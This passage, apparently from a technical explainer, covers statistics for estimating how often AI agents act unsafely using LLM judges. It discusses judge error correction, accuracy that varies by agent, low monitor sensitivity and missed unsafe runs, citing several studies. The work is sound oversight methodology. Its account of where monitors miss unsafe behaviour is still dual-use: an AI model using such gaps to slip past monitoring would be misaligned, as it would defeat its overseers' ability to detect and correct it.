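With 10,000 runs, 200 safe calibration items and 50 unsafe ones, the standard error in the example is 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% rate. The middle term, which comes from estimating *f*, accounts for 97% of the variance. Labelling more unsafe items would therefore hardly reduce the standard error, but increasing the number of safe items to 5,000 would reduce it to 0.3 points.

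Skipping the correction would be better in this example. If the same 250 trusted labels went to randomly chosen runs, the share found unsafe would have a standard error of 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches more generally and find that a corrected judge beats direct human labelling only if it is accurate enough for the rate being estimated. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chat responses, was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

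### Different agents, different error rates

The judge may also be more accurate on some agents than on others, which makes comparing them harder. Suppose two agents both act unsafely in 1% of runs, but one writes longer logs and the judge's false-alarm rate on it is 4% instead of 2%. The reported rates are 2.9% and 4.9%. Correcting both with the first agent's error rates gives 1.0% and 3.2%, which widens the false gap between the agents from 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points.

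Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's J can differ depending on which model's answers it marks. The two judges marked answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, while Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 and 0.18 on the same two sets. In one comparison, using a single calibration for both models being compared gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each of these models, with its interval, before relying on any corrected comparison.

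The correction gives little information about the true rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model judge that monitored transaction agents in production, describes one such batch. It concludes that no reweighting can recover the true rate from such a batch, and that a reported rate near zero is uninformative. That is slightly too strong if the judge's sensitivity is firmly known. With a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 1,000 independent runs would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. The study's own sensitivity estimate is also about 20%, but it can't support even that limit because it counts patterns of failure, while the reported rate counts conversation turns.

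Sensitivity is often harder to estimate than specificity because it requires known unsafe cases. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the human majority apparently found one environment violation in 200 runs, so each judge's measured sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%.

When unsafe actions are rare, having a more careful reviewer read every flag is often simpler. In the 1% example, 1,000 runs produce about 29 flags. Removing the 20 false alarms would leave a rate of 0.9%, with no need to estimate *f*. The review would still miss the one unsafe trajectory in ten that nobody flagged, and finding such misses requires reading a sample of the unflagged trajectories.
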